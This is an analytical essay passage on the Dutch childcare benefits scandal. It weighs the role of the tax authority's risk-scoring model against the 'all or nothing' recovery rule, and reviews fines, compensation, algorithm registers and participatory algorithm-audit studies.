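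The meaning of the nationality indicator stayed in dispute for longer. The state secretary for finance, in a letter to parliament, recalled accepting the data protection authority's conclusions in July 2020 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty International that looking at whether someone was a citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied, reasonably, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality.

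Parents deserve part of the credit for the political change. The link between the complaints and the data protection authority's investigation is documented, and historians can't show such a link for most peripheral groups. But parents also needed allies who could see many cases or had legal powers.

The evidence is much weaker for the one documented change to the model that mattered most to foreign parents, the removal of the citizenship indicator in October 2018. The records confirm the date, but the explanation that the indicator no longer helped to predict errors comes from the tax authority. The first complaints came more than a year before the change, so they may have had some influence. On the available evidence, though, the tax authority removed the indicator for a technical reason.

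### What changed, and where it stands in 2026

The cabinet's resignation, the most visible consequence of the scandal, changed less than one might expect. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* points out that the next government consisted of the same parties under the same prime minister. That government was also backing a bill that would let public agencies and private companies pool data to look for serious crime.

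In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister over the nationality data. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that the fine was €2.75 million and that the tax authority should have deleted the second nationalities of Dutch citizens in January 2014. Further fines of €3.7 million followed over a blacklist that held reports of suspected fraud on at least 244,273 people. The fines were penalties for misusing data and did not compensate any parent.

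Under a separate compensation scheme, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, and 19,000 parents had received that much by June 2021. Amnesty objected that the scheme did not specifically compensate parents for discrimination. It also reported that poor cooperation between agencies and a complicated procedure were delaying payments, and that some parents would wait years. BTW Media warns against treating official forecasts and claims of completion as proof that every family has received full redress.

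Segeren and colleagues also attribute two new ways of supervising algorithms to the scandal: a public register of algorithms that public bodies use, and an "algorithm watchdog" within the data protection authority. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper on public AI registers from 2020, before the cabinet fell, so the scandal more likely gave the idea of a register political support than produced it.

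When Segeren and colleagues studied the watchdog, it had no formal powers over the agencies that used algorithms, and it depended on other supervisors' powers. They found that interest groups also had little formal power. The government had announced that it would make registration mandatory, but listing an algorithm publicly does not give anyone the right to stop its use.

The dispute over whether the state wronged these parents has closed for nearly everyone, but people still disagree about whether the state should score people for fraud. On May 8, 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had warned of discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling and urged a halt to it.

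### Was it the model or the law?

People often attribute the scandal to an algorithm. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a dissertation on how public bodies design algorithmic systems, says in passing that one such system falsely accused the parents. The main rival explanation is that strict recovery rules, which the courts upheld, would have ruined these families with or without a model.

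The dates favor the rival explanation. According to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*, the first large recoveries came after the tax authority settled accounts in 2008 and found that half of all applicants had received too much. It had already taken the position, which people later called "all or nothing", that a parent who did not meet all the conditions had to repay everything. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother who in 2012 received a demand to repay childcare benefit going back to 2008. The model cannot have selected her, because the tax authority did not start using it until 2013.

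The number of checks also suggests that the model did not select most of the victims. At 100 claims a month, staff would have checked about 8,400 claims in the seven years from 2013 to 2019. Even if each claim had come from a different family that the tax authority then mistreated, those families would account for only a fifth of the 42,000 parents who came forward. The calculation is rough, because some of the 42,000 may not have been victims and the alternative rule, checking all claims that scored above 0.8, could have produced more checks. Staff also had other ways of choosing whom to investigate. A special team looked for organized fraud, often by investigating a whole childcare business, and did not depend on the model's scores.

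The "all or nothing" recovery rule demanded the most from the families least able to afford it, because they received the largest benefits for the same childcare bill. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and a family's income is so low that the state covers 96 percent, the highest rate. The family receives €14,400 and should pay €600 itself, but pays only €300. Since 98 percent of the bill has been paid, a proportional rule might let the family keep 98 percent of the benefit and return €288. Under "all or nothing", it has to return the full €14,400. A rich family with the same bill, at the lowest rate of 33.3 percent, would have to return about €5,000.

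A high score alone had much milder consequences, namely a delayed payment and a request for documents. If the tax authority had kept the model but recovered money proportionally, most families with small errors would have faced small bills. The "all or nothing" rule would still have ruined families the authority found by other means, even without the model.

The model affected who was at risk. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an essay on the Dutch Open University's website, describes how the model came to focus on people with low incomes.

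If the model predicted more errors in claims from poorer families, staff mostly checked those claims, so most of the errors they found were there. The tax authority then trained the model on these results. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* explains that this made the selection self-confirming.

Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, and 10 percent of each group's claims contain errors. Staff check 80 claims from the poorer group and find 8 errors, and check 20 from the richer group and find 2. A model that treats all the unchecked claims as correct will estimate that errors are four times as common in the poorer group, although the true rates are equal. It will then select even more poor families for checking.

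The recovery rules probably did most of the financial harm, while the model helped determine which families faced them. Amnesty has good reason to emphasize the model, yet calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The University of Antwerp also lists legal, political and economic causes alongside machine learning. A count of the compensated families whose trouble began with a high score would be better evidence than any of these arguments, and could still show that the model did more harm than the monthly figure suggests.

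Responsibility for the strict rules is less clear. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024) reports that the second parliamentary committee blames the benefits law, which left no room for exceptions, so a typing error in a child's date of birth could cost a family its whole allowance. The museum's account describes "all or nothing" as the tax authority's interpretation of the law. If the museum is right, officials could have chosen a milder reading, and parliament's share of the blame is smaller.

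### What designers have tried since

Some researchers have responded by trying to change how public bodies design algorithms. Nouws proposes, among other things, making someone responsible for the design of the whole system, including its rules and staff as well as its software. In the benefits case, such a person might have asked what would happen to a family after the model selected its claim.

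De Troya and colleagues tested whether an algorithm register gives outsiders enough information to ask questions like that. They worked with a Dutch city whose register listed 18 algorithms in use, and chose Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people wrote based on the law, so unlike the childcare model, it doesn't learn from past cases.

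Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organizations. Six joined the mapping workshops, with the city employees in one session and the outsiders in another. Each received a large printed map of Avola and the organizations around it, based mainly on the register, and noted on it anything missing or unclear. The study's researchers then combined the six maps.

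City employees filled in the chain of political responsibility on the map, from the aldermen who had commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. The register had left out some ways to complain, such as going to court or to the data protection authority, and the civil society advisers added these. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether these covered the current version of the software. The ombudsman's researchers added the least. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and the other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

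De Troya and colleagues used the combined map to work out how Avola could harm someone. In one scenario, a citizen's record is out of date, so Avola wrongly recommends refusing the benefit. The caseworker trusts the program because it seems only to apply the law. The citizen complains, but the city deals with each complaint separately, so nobody notices that the same error is affecting other people. The parents in the childcare scandal were in a similar position until the daycare center in Almere compared their cases.

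The register alone would not have revealed these hazards. It stated that the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but not what the assessment had found. The researchers obtained the assessment and found no evidence of rights violations. The assessment's only answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

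The workshops improved the map and the safety analysis, but de Troya and colleagues don't report any change to Avola or to the register. The harms they describe are possibilities, and eight people from one city cannot show how well the approach would work elsewhere. No welfare applicants took part, because the researchers deliberately chose people who already act on citizens' behalf and have the expertise to question a public body. This was practical, but it leaves the applicants as implicated actors, so their problems appear on the map only if somebody else thinks of them.

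An earlier American project worked more closely with the people affected. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, first planned the toolkit for government employees. A civil rights organization persuaded them to design it for community organizers instead, so a group outside government changed who the artifact was for. The toolkit has a flowchart for recognizing algorithmic systems, a list of questions to ask about them, and an interactive demonstration of facial recognition. Community members found the technical language overwhelming, while the data scientists advising the project wanted more of it. The team kept revising the text to suit both.

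The flowchart met a need that the team had found in earlier research in Seattle, where city staff did not regard any of their surveillance technologies as algorithmic, although several used machine learning. The list of questions covers both harm from a system's mistakes and discrimination by a system that works correctly. Asking about such discrimination could have been useful in the Netherlands, where the citizenship indicator was discriminatory even while it helped to predict errors.
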